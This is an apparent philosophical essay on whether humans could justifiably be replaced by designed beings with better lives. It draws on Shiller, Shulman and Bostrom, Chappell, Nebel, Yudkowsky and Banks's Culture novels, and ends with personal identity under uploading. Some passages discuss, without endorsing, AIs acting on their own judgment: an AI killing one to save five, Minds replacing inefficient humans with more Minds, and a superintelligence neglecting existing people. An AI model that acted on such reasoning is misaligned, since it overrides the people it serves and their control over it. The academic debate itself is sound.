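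Suppose we go on heating the planet for profit. The people who suffer may owe their existence to that decision, because different people would have been born under a different policy. So we haven't made them worse off. If our choice is still wrong, it must be because we chose the worse of two possible futures. But then we also have a reason to choose the better of two futures when we could simply leave things as they are. Shiller adds that nearly every long-range policy does some good and some harm, so we could hardly justify any of them if only the harms counted.

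He considers improving humans instead, but replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that evolution did not make for easy repair, and that even a perfected human would need food and space. Shulman and Bostrom make the related point that radical changes to a human mind might destroy the person's identity. In his laws, Yudkowsky likewise advises changing the environment before changing minds, and preferring small changes to minds over big ones. A designer of new minds can be bolder because she has no existing person to damage.

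Shiller admits that readers may treat his argument as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions is false because its conclusion is unacceptable. He suggests three assumptions they might reject. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. They could hold that we owe very little to future generations. Or they could maintain that humans have some value that is hard to replace, though he thinks it would be ad hoc to say that this value is our naturalness. Only the last option matters for the complexity of value, and a small example shows how much irreplaceable value humans would need for it to succeed.

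### What it costs to keep ten humans

Suppose there are ten humans and 1,000 units of resources. Each human uses 10 units and has a life with a value of 10. A designed life uses 1 unit and has a value of 20.

If designed beings get everything, the total value is 1,000 × 20 = 20,000. If the humans keep their 100 units, it is 900 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 18,100. Keeping the humans therefore lowers the total by 1,900, or 190 per human. The total is higher without them unless each human's survival has an extra value of at least 190, beyond the 10 that her life is already worth.

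We can write the extra weight that each human needs as

*w* = *cv* − *h*,

where *c* is the amount of resources she uses, *v* is the value that designed lives would produce from each unit, and *h* is the value of her own life. Here *w* = 10 × 20 − 10 = 190. If we make her life exactly as good as a designed life, so that *h* is 20, she still needs an extra weight of 180. So the problem is mostly that humans are expensive, and improving their lives does little to solve it. If engineers later learn to run the same designed lives on a tenth of a unit each, *v* rises to 200 and the required weight to 1,990. Any fixed weight, however generous it looks today, protects humans only until the technology gets good enough.

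A richer world does not change the required weight, but it shrinks the share of the total lost by keeping the humans. With a million units, keeping the ten humans still lowers the total by 1,900, but that is now less than a hundredth of one percent of the 20 million available. Someone who wants to maximize the total still has the same reason to replace them, though someone who has doubts about maximizing it may find the loss trivial.

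Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would then have about 99.99% of what she wants, and ordinary humans might have more than 90% of what they want, because digital minds would make the world astronomically wealthy. Making this division more likely, and making it less likely that either group gets everything, therefore seems attractive as a hedge against moral error or a way to avoid conflict. I think this is one of the better reasons to expect that humans could keep a place in such a world, but it depends on moral uncertainty and bargaining, so it would work equally well if human values were simple. The compromise also has to survive after digital minds outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it, and they ask whether it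 is objectionable to engineer someone's preferences so that she will consent.

### Diminishing returns and variety

The example assumes that the thousandth designed life adds as much value as the first. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, defends views on which the value that a new life adds to a population depends on what other lives already exist. To see the effect, suppose that *n* designed lives are worth 600√*n* in total. Then 900 of them are worth 18,000, as before, but 1,000 are worth only about 18,974. Keeping the humans still gives 18,100. The difference is now about 874, so each human needs an extra weight of about 87. (That is the figure for keeping all ten or none. If we can also keep some of them, saving the tenth takes a weight of nearly 90, because resources become more valuable to the designed population as it shrinks.)

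On this assumption, wealth does help the humans. In a world with *R* units, giving them 100 units reduces the value of the designed population by about 30,000/√*R*. When *R* is roughly 90,000, that loss is 100, which equals the value of the ten human lives. In any richer world, replacing the humans would lower the total value, even if their lives got no extra weight.

But this result depends on leaving the humans outside the square root. If their lives are just versions of the same thing that use more resources, they should be subject to the same diminishing returns. If we count each human as half a designed life, since a human life is worth half as much, the total with the humans is 600√905, or about 18,050, and the required weight goes back up to 92. At 90,000 units it is still about 9.5. It never falls to zero, because 10 units can always support either ten designed lives or one human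 life, which counts as half a designed one. Diminishing returns can protect humans only if humans contribute something different in kind.

Shiller considers the objection that we should preserve humanity for the sake of diversity, just as we preserve gorillas and blue whales. He grants that a world with the maximum number of identical creatures would lose something of value. But he thinks designed creatures could be far more varied than humans, who all have much the same physiology, psychology and interests. He also suggests that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives just to increase diversity. This unfairness may be a reason to have fewer children, but it doesn't justify replacing people who are already alive.

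His best reply is that diversity would require only a token number of humans. Suppose, in the original example, that having any humans in the world at all is worth 1,000. Keeping the first human loses 190, so it is well worth it. Keeping a second loses another 190 and adds no new kind of being, so a maximizer would replace the other nine. A lasting species would need a few more people, but they could be any people, including ones born later. An argument from variety therefore protects a sample of the species but does very little for the particular people alive now.

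Yudkowsky's values also may not include this sort of variety. His requirement of novelty applies within a life. Nobody gets bored because a stranger in another galaxy has had much the same experiences, so variety across a whole population must be a separate value. Most people probably care about it to some degree, but the complexity of value doesn't entail that they do. A formula as short as 600√*n* gives diminishing returns, and a very long formula might count every good life equally.

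### Keeping things because they exist

The arguments so far compare how much value different futures contain. But Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favor of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. One reason is that we can value a particular thing as the thing it is, not only for the value it contains. Another is that a thing can matter to someone because of her special relation to it. Cohen also thinks we have to accept some things as given, rather than treat everything as open to improvement.

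If someone happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one, Cohen thinks she has mistreated the original by treating it as a mere vessel of aesthetic value. This thought naturally extends to humans, who exist, are valuable, and nearly all have a special relation to somebody. But suppose ten units of resources can support either one human life worth 10 or ten designed lives worth 200 in total. To favor the human, a bias toward existing things would have to count existing lives for at least twenty times their ordinary value. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book that reprints Cohen's essay, describes his bias as non-absolute. It might well be strong enough to protect a statue from replacement by a somewhat better one, but too weak to protect humans in this case.

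Cohen's view also protects whatever happens to exist. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) illustrates this problem using All Souls College, Oxford, one of Cohen's favorite examples of something worth preserving. If the college admitted undergraduates, hosted birthday parties for small children and became a Christian rock label, and we could then reverse all this, Cohen would surely want to. But his principle would give us a reason to preserve the college as it had become, and no reason to restore it. Similarly, the principle would count against replacing humans with designed beings today, but once the replacement had happened, it would count against removing any of the designed beings to bring the humans back.

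Nebel proposes instead that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when and because that is good for *it*. Living longer is good for the ten humans, since it makes their lives as a whole go better. But Nebel accepts the common view that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing, so the designed beings would lose nothing if nobody made them. This principle explains better than Cohen's bias does why existing humans might have priority over their possible replacements.

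Nebel's principle might even apply to humanity as a whole. He is inclined to think that friendships, ecosystems and works of art also have a good of their own, so that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship. If humanity is like that, dwindling away could be bad for it, even if nobody died early or minded. That would be an objection to Shiller's peaceful version of extinction, to which many of the other arguments don't apply. But Nebel also thinks that prolonging a conversation past its proper end does it no good. Anyone who uses his principle to defend the species would have to explain why the same isn't true of humanity.

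A consequentialist, who judges actions by the value of their results, can capture some of Cohen's intuitions without any special bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that a consequentialist could count historical significance as a source of value in its own right. Historical significance is an exception to the rule that a designer can supply any quality on the list, because even a creature designed to be wiser and kinder than any human would not be one of the beings who built the first cities. In the example, however, historical significance would be one more term in the sum, and it would have to be worth 190 for each person.

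None of these principles requires human values to be complex. Someone who cared only about statues could still refuse to trade an old statue for a better one.

### People and the well-being they contain

Chappell distinguishes between valuing people and valuing the well-being they contain. He calls a utilitarian a *utility fundamentalist* if she relieves Bob's agony only because she wants the universe to contain less pain. She cares about experiences, not about the people who have them. A *welfarist* relieves Bob's pain because it is bad for Bob. If both became convinced, however strangely, that this pain was good for Bob in itself, the welfarist would lose that reason to relieve it, but the utility fundamentalist would be as eager to relieve it as before.

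A welfarist could still treat people as interchangeable contributors to a total, so Chappell wants to count each person's interests as a separate final value. *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) responds to Seth Lazar, who thinks the view under attack is a straw man. Lazar argues that total well-being is just the well-being of all the individuals taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake already values the parts.

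But it does seem possible to value a whole for its own sake and its parts only as contributions to it. Chappell's example is a foot massage. He doesn't care which foot gets it, provided it would be equally pleasant, because what he wants is pleasure of that kind. It would be a serious mistake to feel that way about two people.

This affects how we should feel about replacing the ten humans. If you replace ten people with a hundred happier ones, you lose ten separate things of value and should regret each loss for that person's sake, whereas you have nothing to regret about investing $5 and getting $10 back. But the totals are still 20,000 and 18,100, and counting the humans' interests separately does not give those interests more weight.

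The humans in this exchange exist, though, and the designed beings don't. Chappell says that we may be unable to want a merely possible person to exist for her own sake, since there is no such person, but that we can want it for the sake of the world. He leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier new ones, and he thinks respect for the separateness of persons doesn't settle the question.

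He does offer one consideration that favors the humans. Death is bad partly because it thwarts people's plans, and that could outweigh the slight gain from replacing someone with a marginally happier substitute. In the example, the thwarted plans would have to be worth 190 per person. Under Shiller's proposal, people would carry out most of their plans and die of old age, so only plans that involve later generations would be thwarted.

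A hedonist could accept everything Chappell says here by holding that pleasure is the only thing good for anyone and that each person's pleasure matters separately. So the distinction between people and their well-being is a separate claim that has to be added to the complexity of value.

### Existing people and possible people

Person-affecting views, such as the narrow theory that McMahan rejects, go further and make the difference between actual and possible people decisive. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." Ralf Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* defends such views against the charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers of good. He thinks the charge is true only of impersonal utilitarianism.

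On a strict version, we have no reason to create a thousand designed lives just because they would be excellent. Keeping the humans is worth 100 and replacing them is worth nothing, so the humans need no extra weight, however few resources the designed lives need or however wonderful they become. This protects humans far more strongly than anything in the last three sections.

The strict version is hard to accept for other reasons. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and might even give us a reason not to if doing so required sacrifices now. They think most people would reject it, but that a weaker version, which gives some extra weight to existing people, may have wider appeal. We would then have to ask again whether the extra weight comes to 190.

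Even the strict version stops working once the designed beings exist, because they are then actual people too, and their well-being counts as much as anyone's. Shulman and Bostrom note that if humans were no longer useful, a simple utilitarian would then transfer all resources to these beings and let humanity perish. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued along these lines that humans have a reason not to create such beings.

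A person-affecting view also gives the species little protection. Suppose the ten humans live out their lives in comfort and must decide who comes next. Neither ten human children nor a hundred designed ones exist yet, so the view gives no reason to create either group for its own sake. The humans may want children of their own very much, and that counts. But if they are content with artificial heirs, as Shiller hopes, the view gives no reason to object.

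Yudkowsky himself gives priority to existing people, but for a different reason, which he draws from physics in *For The People Who Are Still Alive* (2008). If space is infinite, there should be an exact duplicate of you within about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ meters. Some theories of cosmology, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also suggest that reality is large enough for every plausible person to exist somewhere. In that case, declining to create people here doesn't deprive them of existence, because they will be born elsewhere, but we can affect how good their lives are when they are born here.

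So a society that routinely killed its citizens and replaced them with happier babies would only be making this region one where people die young, since those babies would exist elsewhere anyway. Yudkowsky concludes that people who already exist here have a "much stronger claim" on our help than people who haven't been born here, though he says he is not sure the argument makes sense.

One reader, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Carl, objected that a superintelligence could instead look for minds that are rare across the whole universe and run copies of them. It would take fewer copies to improve the prospects of a rare mind than of a common one, and the people around us are probably common. On Yudkowsky's own premises, the superintelligence might therefore neglect existing people almost entirely. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't want his case to depend on the details. He said that in a large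 enough universe, he worries less about creating diversity and more about the average quality of life. That answer also weakens the argument from variety, because the varied beings we fail to create would exist somewhere else.

The argument depends on the size of the universe, not on the complexity of value, and it would apply even to creatures who valued only pleasure. It also gives no reason to reject Shiller's gradual replacement. If all possible babies are born somewhere, we may as well arrange for the ones born here to be those with the best lives, who by assumption are the designed ones.

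### A ban on killing

A simple ban on killing rules out the violent version of the exchange, whatever the totals are. But who has to obey the ban depends on the reason for it.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky defends a rule against murder on the basis of human psychology. He argues that evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use that power for themselves. Someone's belief that a murder would be for the best is therefore poor evidence that it would be, and people with such brains do better to follow the rule even when breaking it seems beneficial. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialist reasoning one level up, and he denies that the rule is right in itself.

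This rule protects humans well against a person who has become convinced that he should wipe out humanity and replace it with creatures of his own design, because he is the sort of person the rule is for. It does not obviously protect humans from an AI. Yudkowsky says he would not endorse the same rule for a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates and were not prone to being corrupted by power. If a well-designed AI judged that it should kill one person to save five, he would not take that as a sign that something had gone wrong, though he would expect a superintelligence to find a better option.

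It doesn't follow that he would let an AI kill ten people to create a hundred better lives. The five people in his case already exist, and two months later he argued that existing people have the stronger claim. But then his objection to killing the ten would rest on that claim rather than on the ban on killing. McMahan's constraint is different because it depends on facts about the victims rather than the killer, so an AI with perfect judgment and no lust for power would have the same reason to respect it as we do.

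## Humans living beside superior minds in the Culture novels

An AI that respected the ban on killing might still leave humans with nothing important to do. Iain M. Banks explored this possibility in his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Culture is a rich and peaceful civilization where people live beside Minds, conscious AIs of enormous intelligence. The Minds look after people and show no interest in replacing them with anything more efficient. Yudkowsky still thinks the people of the Culture lack something important, and his explanation is some of the best evidence that his view protects existing humans.

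### Life under the Minds

Banks writes in *A few notes on The Culture* that the Culture has about thirty trillion people. He calls them humans, though they descend from seven or eight humanoid species, none of them from Earth. They have no money, and they work only as a hobby. Glands in their brains release drugs on command. They usually live for 350 to 400 years, but anyone can choose to become biologically immortal or have their personality transcribed into an AI.

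Most humans in the Culture live on Orbitals, gigantic artificial rings that circle a star. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the Mind in charge of an Orbital controls all its functions and monitors the inhabitants to make sure they are content. Anyone can call a vote on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. But a Mind or another machine usually carries out the decision, and Banks describes the levers of power as widely distributed and "very short". The starships don't need people, and humans on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites."

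Banks writes that people hate to feel useless, so comfort alone would not satisfy the Culture's citizens. The Culture therefore has an organization called Contact, which seeks out less fortunate civilizations and tries to improve them. Few citizens ever meet a Contact ship, but its good works let them feel useful indirectly.

Yudkowsky thinks rescuing other civilizations is a poor foundation for a society. The Culture could run out of civilizations to rescue, and until then the Minds could do the work faster without human help. If life in the Culture is good, he argues, it needs no further justification, and if it isn't, the Culture should change how people live.

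### The extra lion

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky first judges the Culture by fun theory. Its people play very complicated games, but the games have no lasting consequences. When they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out themselves. They don't get smarter with age. Yudkowsky thinks they ought to grow into Minds over time, and he suspects that their failure to grow is connected to their willingness to die after four centuries.

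Yudkowsky considers the Minds themselves a bigger problem, and he explains why with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children enter Narnia and help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan has raised an army before they arrive and defeats her himself. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could then lead the army themselves. In his view, the Minds likewise take the role of main character away from the people of the Culture. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes the critic David Pattie, who observes that the Minds play out the main plot of the novel *Excession* over the humans' heads.

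Yudkowsky argues that a law against meddling wouldn't fix the Culture, because the Minds' manipulation of people is only part of the problem. He asks readers to imagine a society with the same technology, wealth, freedom and lifespans but no Minds, and he expects them to prefer it. If the Culture couldn't exist without its Minds, he says, then they are a necessary evil.

If we count only how many people live as long as they choose, the Culture does about as well as any civilization could, so this complaint is not about survival. But the human term *H* counts only people who live on *in the way they want*. People who are safe and comfortable but have no influence over their civilization may not meet that condition.

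### From preferences to a nonsentient superintelligence

Yudkowsky's argument has roughly five steps:

1. We have nothing except our own preferences from which to construct the future.
2. If people could have long life, health and room to grow either way, they would rather not have new superintelligent persons created in their midst.
3. A superintelligence that is not a person could provide those benefits.
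4. Nobody can undo the creation of a sentient superintelligence, whereas a nonsentient one can become sentient later.
5. The first superintelligence should therefore be nonsentient if possible. Existing people should grow at a pace that suits them, and then decide what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it.

The first step treats humans only as specifiers. The second step makes them bearers because they happen to want a continuing role for themselves. So this argument for protecting humans needs a premise about what humans want, and the complexity of their preferences doesn't supply it. Yudkowsky himself calls the preference for a continuing role informative but not conclusive.

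The evidence for the second step is thin. Hanson complained in the comments that Yudkowsky was only stating his own intuitions, which probably differed greatly from most people's. Yudkowsky answered that he had described what bothered him, with Narnia as an especially clear case, and that he didn't know what further argument anyone could offer about what people ultimately value. A reader called luzr said he would definitely want superintelligences nearby, if only for the diversity, and that he didn't expect to be the main character anyway.

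Banks also liked the idea of living there. In a CNN interview quoted in the blog post *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008), he called the Culture "my secular heaven". But he was presumably comparing it with life on Earth, while Yudkowsky asks people to compare it with an equally wonderful society that has no Minds. Someone could want to move to the Culture and still prefer the society without Minds, so Banks's enthusiasm is little evidence for or against the premise.

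The third step raises a different difficulty. It is fairly plausible that only a person can take over as main character, since nobody sees a power station that way, even if a city depends on it. But people can feel useless whether or not the machine is conscious. A doctor is just as unnecessary if an unconscious machine treats all her patients better than she could. The machine would also have to leave people some problems to solve, which may be why Yudkowsky specifies in *31 Laws of Fun* that the AIs should be neither sentient nor meddlesome.

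### Why nobody can take back a new mind

Yudkowsky gave a more basic reason for caution in the essays that led up to *Amputation of Destiny*. He imagines that someone creates a sentient AI, which gets lonely and creates trillions of companions, each a separate person. They are friendly, pay for the space they use, and enjoy their lives. They also care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes, and one day they ask for the vote.

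If humans refuse, they become a tiny aristocracy ruling trillions of people with equal moral standing. If they agree, the galaxy might end up as 0.1% worthwhile human pursuits and 99.9% cheesecake. They can't delete the newcomers, since that would be killing people. Yudkowsky advises against getting into this position.

A single new mind could cause similar trouble. If a superintelligence ran a trillion streams of thought, and each counted morally as much as a human being, its interests might outweigh those of everyone on Earth. Designers can rewrite a nonsentient program to correct their mistakes without wronging it.

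The advantage of waiting can be put in simple terms. Suppose that a new kind of mind turns out well with probability *p*, for a gain of *G*, and otherwise turns out badly, for a loss of *L*. Creating it now has an expected value of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Suppose also that waiting costs *c*, and that people learn in the meantime how it would turn out. They will then create it only if the result is good, so waiting is worth *pG* − *c*. Waiting is therefore better whenever

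*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

If there is a 90% chance of success and failure would lose 1,000 units of value, it is worth giving up as many as 100 units to wait. That is a strong reason to delay, but only until people know enough. It would apply equally to a society of Minds deciding whether to create something greater than itself.

Waiting might be very risky because, as one reader of *Amputation of Destiny* pointed out, a builder who insists on high standards may lose the race to somebody with lower ones. It is also uncertain whether a superintelligence can be nonsentient. Yudkowsky worries that an AI trying to predict people in detail might simulate them so closely that the simulations were conscious. To prevent this, he wants a test that identifies computations that are definitely not people. He thinks building a nonsentient superintelligence is probably easier than devising such a test, but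 admits he is somewhat confused about the subject.

### Six billion squishy things

Yudkowsky imagines a critic accusing him of caring far too much about the "six billion squishy things who happen to be alive today", compared with all of space and time. This resembles the replacement argument, since the people alive now are a negligible share of those who could ever exist.

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the numbers, but he answers that the past has already seen enough sacrifice and that he isn't sure the future can be separated so neatly from the present. He wants concern for the living to carry into the future, so he will start by showing it himself. He argues that a future that began by casually trampling six billion people would keep that casual attitude to the welfare of sentient beings.

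This passage goes well beyond the complexity and fragility of value. Yudkowsky cares about these particular people and does not treat them as temporary stores of good values. But his concern is for "the living", not the human species. Minds, if they existed, would be alive too, so the same principle would protect them from being replaced.

Yudkowsky also leaves open how much he would give up for the people alive now. When he asks which of two futures people would prefer, he stipulates that both are available and that there is no particular need for heroic self-sacrifice. In the earlier example, keeping each human required an extra weight of 190. Somebody could agree with everything he says about the living and still let them be replaced if keeping them required that much, though his refusal to accept another "chunk of pain" for the sake of the future suggests that he would not.

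The protection he describes is also temporary. He writes that existing people might prefer to remain the main characters "for now". People created later could be Minds from the start, or have emotions that don't make them feel overshadowed. Since he also expects existing people to grow into Minds, his preferred future could eventually contain nobody we would recognize as human. By then, everyone alive today would have had the chance to help decide what came next.

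If being overshadowed is bad because people mind it, one solution is to create people who don't mind. Yudkowsky accepts this for people who don't exist yet. Existing people are a harder case, because he advises in his laws against changing people's minds when changing their environment would be enough. So the argument protects existing people who dislike being surpassed, but offers very little protection to luzr, who doesn't care whether he is the main character.

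Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for restraint is that the decision isn't his alone to make. He says he will not create, on his own authority, a sentient superintelligence that might conclude that humanity had passed on the torch. Doing so would take away other people's destinies without asking them, which explains the essay's title. The same caution is part of the reason he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligence follows humanity's extrapolated wishes. But this objection is to one person deciding for everyone, so it would not apply if humanity as a whole chose to hand over the torch.

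### The first person to become a Mind

Keeping new superintelligences out of the way may only postpone the problem. A reader called Zubon pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, at least one of the six billion will want to do it immediately. Even if everyone grows only as fast as is good for them, for somebody that will be very fast. That person would then overshadow everyone else, much as a Mind would.

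Yudkowsky suggested two solutions, both of which need an authority that nobody can defy. One is to separate people who grow too fast from everyone else. This fits his view quite well, because he objects only to superior minds on the same playing field. He believes the universe is large enough to contain minds far greater than his own, and they don't trouble him.

The other solution is to run people's minds at different speeds. Suppose Ada's abilities double every 10 years of her own experience and Ben's every 100. If Ada's mind runs at a tenth of the speed of Ben's, both double their abilities once a century by the calendar. After a thousand years, both have doubled them ten times, but Ada has experienced only 100 years and Ben all 1,000.

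Other readers objected to this. One noted that Ada loses years of life she might have wanted. Another thought that people would care a lot about how fast they were running, and that society would split into groups that could hardly talk to each other. An hour's conversation for Ben would last six minutes for Ada. Equal growth also preserves any head start. If Ada began with twice Ben's ability, she would still have twice as much after a thousand years, and the absolute gap would be 1,024 times as large.

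Zubon also objected on moral grounds that it seems odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for anyone that smart. Yudkowsky sees this as a coordination problem. Without limits, people might have to grow faster than they wanted just to keep up, and a rule could spare them that. This is a good reply for people who would rather grow slowly, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to become a Mind tomorrow. She would give up some of her freedom so that others could keep their standing.

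One reader proposed creating many new people who care little about status, so that every existing human could stand out among them. He conceded that this wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted to outdo the other existing humans. It would also mean designing the newcomers' emotions partly to make the original humans feel important. Even if the newcomers were perfectly happy, this would fit badly with Yudkowsky's rule that citizens should not be sculpted material.

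### The case for living under the Minds

Banks's defenders think that humans need the Minds. Another reader of *Amputation of Destiny* argued that people who seek glory and power have repeatedly destroyed human civilizations, and that only something like the Minds could stop them. *The Culture*, an article about the novels, quotes a commentator who thinks that Banks placed what is best in humans "beyond corruption" by giving all power to benign Minds, and that no liberal anarchy could work otherwise.

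The argument from human corruption is serious, and Yudkowsky accepts its premise, as his defense of the rule against murder shows. But it only supports having a powerful guardian, which need not be conscious. If a nonsentient superintelligence could prevent wars and tyranny equally well, people could have the safety of the Culture without its Minds. To defend the Minds themselves, we need to show either that nothing unconscious could do their job or that their company is worth having. Another reader took the second approach, pointing out that people and Minds in the novels often become friends.

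Banks also thought that people could accept being surpassed. In an interview that Roberts (2014) published, he said that people in the Culture create art because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, not to prove their brilliance, since they know that almost any Mind could do better. In a scene from *Look to Windward*, as one of Yudkowsky's readers remembered it, the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write music as beautiful as his. The Mind says that it could, but that this doesn't diminish his achievement, and it compares composing to climbing a mountain when a helicopter could fly you to the top. Audiences in the novel seem to agree, since they are so eager to hear Ziller's new work in person that they trade favors for tickets, The New Atlantis reports, even though they could attend a perfect simulation.

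The comparison works well for activities that people value for their own sake, but less well for those they value for the results. If a climber were lying injured near the summit, her friends should send the helicopter, even if they would find walking up more meaningful. Curing diseases, preventing wars and governing a society are more like the rescue than the climb. In the Culture, people can still compose, play and explore, but a Mind should usually do anything that other people's lives depend on. So Banks has a decent answer to the fear of being surpassed, but he doesn't give people back the kind of influence that Yudkowsky wants for them.

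Humans in the Culture are safe mainly because the Minds are kind. In *Consider Phlebas*, one character predicts that the Minds will eventually notice how wasteful and inefficient humans are. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that trade would protect humans even from unsentimental Minds. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything.

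Another reader explained why this fails when the two parties compete for the same resources. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If both already exist, the human's single widget is a small gain. But if the matter that supports the human could support a second Mind instead, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human could make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade therefore gives the Minds a reason to employ a human who already exists, but not to keep feeding her when the same resources could support another Mind.

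Kindness may protect people much better than trade does, provided that it lasts and the Minds know what they are doing, but sometimes they don't. In *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly encouraged a movement against the caste system of an alien species, the Chelgrians, and set off a civil war in which billions died. The New Atlantis suggests that the Minds can manage people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much worse at predicting anyone else.

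Even if the Minds never made a mistake, the commentator's defense would leave humans in a weak position. One reason for protecting humans was that nobody else could reliably hold their values. But if the Minds have everything that is best in humans and can't be corrupted, they hold those values more reliably than humans do. Banks said in Roberts's interview that what we call human values, such as intelligence, empathy and altruism, are more like "sentient values". On that view, Minds could have all of these values in a galaxy without humans.

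## Humans who are uploaded and then change

Yudkowsky would let people grow into Minds. If everyone alive today did, the galaxy might have no humans left, even though everyone who used to be human was still there. Whether anyone would have lost anything depends on what happens to a person during the change.

In a hypothetical case, a machine scans the brain of a 70-year-old woman called Nora, destroying it in the process, and a computer runs the result. The upload remembers Nora's childhood and asks to speak to her daughter. Over the next thousand years it improves its memory, concentration and emotional range, a little at a time. By the end it thinks in ways no human could follow and has kept very little of what Nora wanted or believed. Nora may have ceased to exist at some point, and philosophers disagree about when.

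### Is the upload Nora?

Surviving is different from staying similar. Two new billiard balls can be exactly alike without being the same ball, and a ball is still the same ball after someone paints it red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns that people often confuse the two ideas. A friend who says that Nora has been a different person since her divorce assumes that Nora still exists, but the scan raises the question of whether she does.

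Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism, and most think we last only as long as that organism stays alive. Nora's organism died in the scanner, so on this view she died too, and the upload is someone new who has her memories. Animalism awkwardly implies that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would stay behind without it. But it fits the ordinary belief that you were once a foetus, although nothing in your psychology goes back that far.

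Since the early twentieth century, most philosophers writing about personal identity have preferred some kind of psychological continuity. Two stages of a life are psychologically *connected* if the later one's mental states exist largely because of the earlier one's, as when an experience causes a memory. They are psychologically *continuous* if a chain of such connections joins them. The chain is needed because an old woman may remember her career as a lawyer but nothing of her student days, although she remembered them well as a lawyer, and she is still the same person as that student. On this view the upload is Nora, provided that copying a brain onto a computer is the right kind of cause. According to the encyclopedia, Sydney Shoemaker thinks a transfer of brain states could move a person from one body to another, and Peter Unger thinks it could not.

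Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters. Weir (2024) applies his reasoning to uploads in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*. If one computer runs Nora's mind, psychological continuity makes the upload Nora. But if two computers run it, the uploads can't both be Nora, since they are two people and she is one, and neither has the better claim. The usual solution is that continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch, so neither upload is Nora. But then a second successful copy would be as bad for her as death, which seems absurd. On Parfit's view, Nora should care that somebody in the future is continuous with her, and whether that person is strictly *her* has no importance of its own. Karnofsky applies the same basic idea to digital people in *What counts as death* and finds that it removes most of the paradoxes.

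These theories give different values for *H*, the share of existing humans who live on in the way they want. If everyone uploads and the uploads are all delighted with the result, *H* is 0 for an animalist and may be 1 for someone who accepts psychological continuity. Parfit would say we should measure how strongly future people continue the lives of those alive now, instead of *H*.

### Replacing a brain one percent at a time

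David Chalmers offers an argument for survival that doesn't assume any of these theories. As Weir describes it, surgeons replace 1% of a brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. The patient surely survives, since otherwise the ordinary death of neurons might be killing us without our noticing. The same reasoning applies to each further 1%, so she survives the replacement of her whole brain. The speed of the replacement shouldn't matter, which suggests that she would also survive an instant upload.

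Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100%. Unlike the bricks, the circuits work, but citing this as the reason the patient survives assumes that preserving function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir also reports an objection by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider that relatives' acceptance is poor evidence of survival, because they would accept a perfect impostor just as readily.

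Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, disagree about uploading. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that it raises no harder problems of identity than the body swaps philosophers have long discussed. The New Atlantis reports that Patrick Hopkins, also a transhumanist philosopher, thinks that uploading will not preserve identity, and that people who hope for uploading treat the mind as separate from matter.

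### The pattern view

Yudkowsky thinks a person is a pattern, not particular matter. In *Timeless Identity*, he argues from quantum mechanics that particles of the same kind have no individual identities, and that experiments can distinguish our world from one where they do. So there is no fact about whether you are made of the same atoms as yesterday. If a machine on Mars built an exact duplicate of you while you stayed on Earth, he writes, there would be "two originals" and no copy, so neither would have a special claim to be you.

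The pattern of synapses and firing neurons carries over from day to day, along with the causal links by which each state produces the next. This is why Yudkowsky thinks that freezing a person's brain and reconstructing it fifty years later would change her less than a night of dreams that she forgets by morning. *Changing Emotions* gives uploading as an example of an informationally trivial change. He is less certain about continuity of consciousness, but he hasn't quite given up the notion because he has no better one to rely on.

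Yudkowsky also thinks Parfit gave up on identity too early. Parfit imagined scientists replacing more and more of someone's cells with exact duplicates, and described a reductionist who considers the question "Will it still be me?" empty. Yudkowsky answers that swapping identical particles is not an event, so the reductionist can say that he will live.

The physics rules out less than this suggests. Animalists require an organism to go on living, not to keep its atoms, which every organism constantly sheds and replaces. An upload also isn't an atom-by-atom duplicate, since it runs on chips that are physically nothing like neurons. To cover uploads, Yudkowsky needs the further premise that any change that preserves the pattern of neural firing also preserves the person. People who already favor psychological continuity will find that plausible, but quantum mechanics doesn't establish it.

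### Deleting one of two copies

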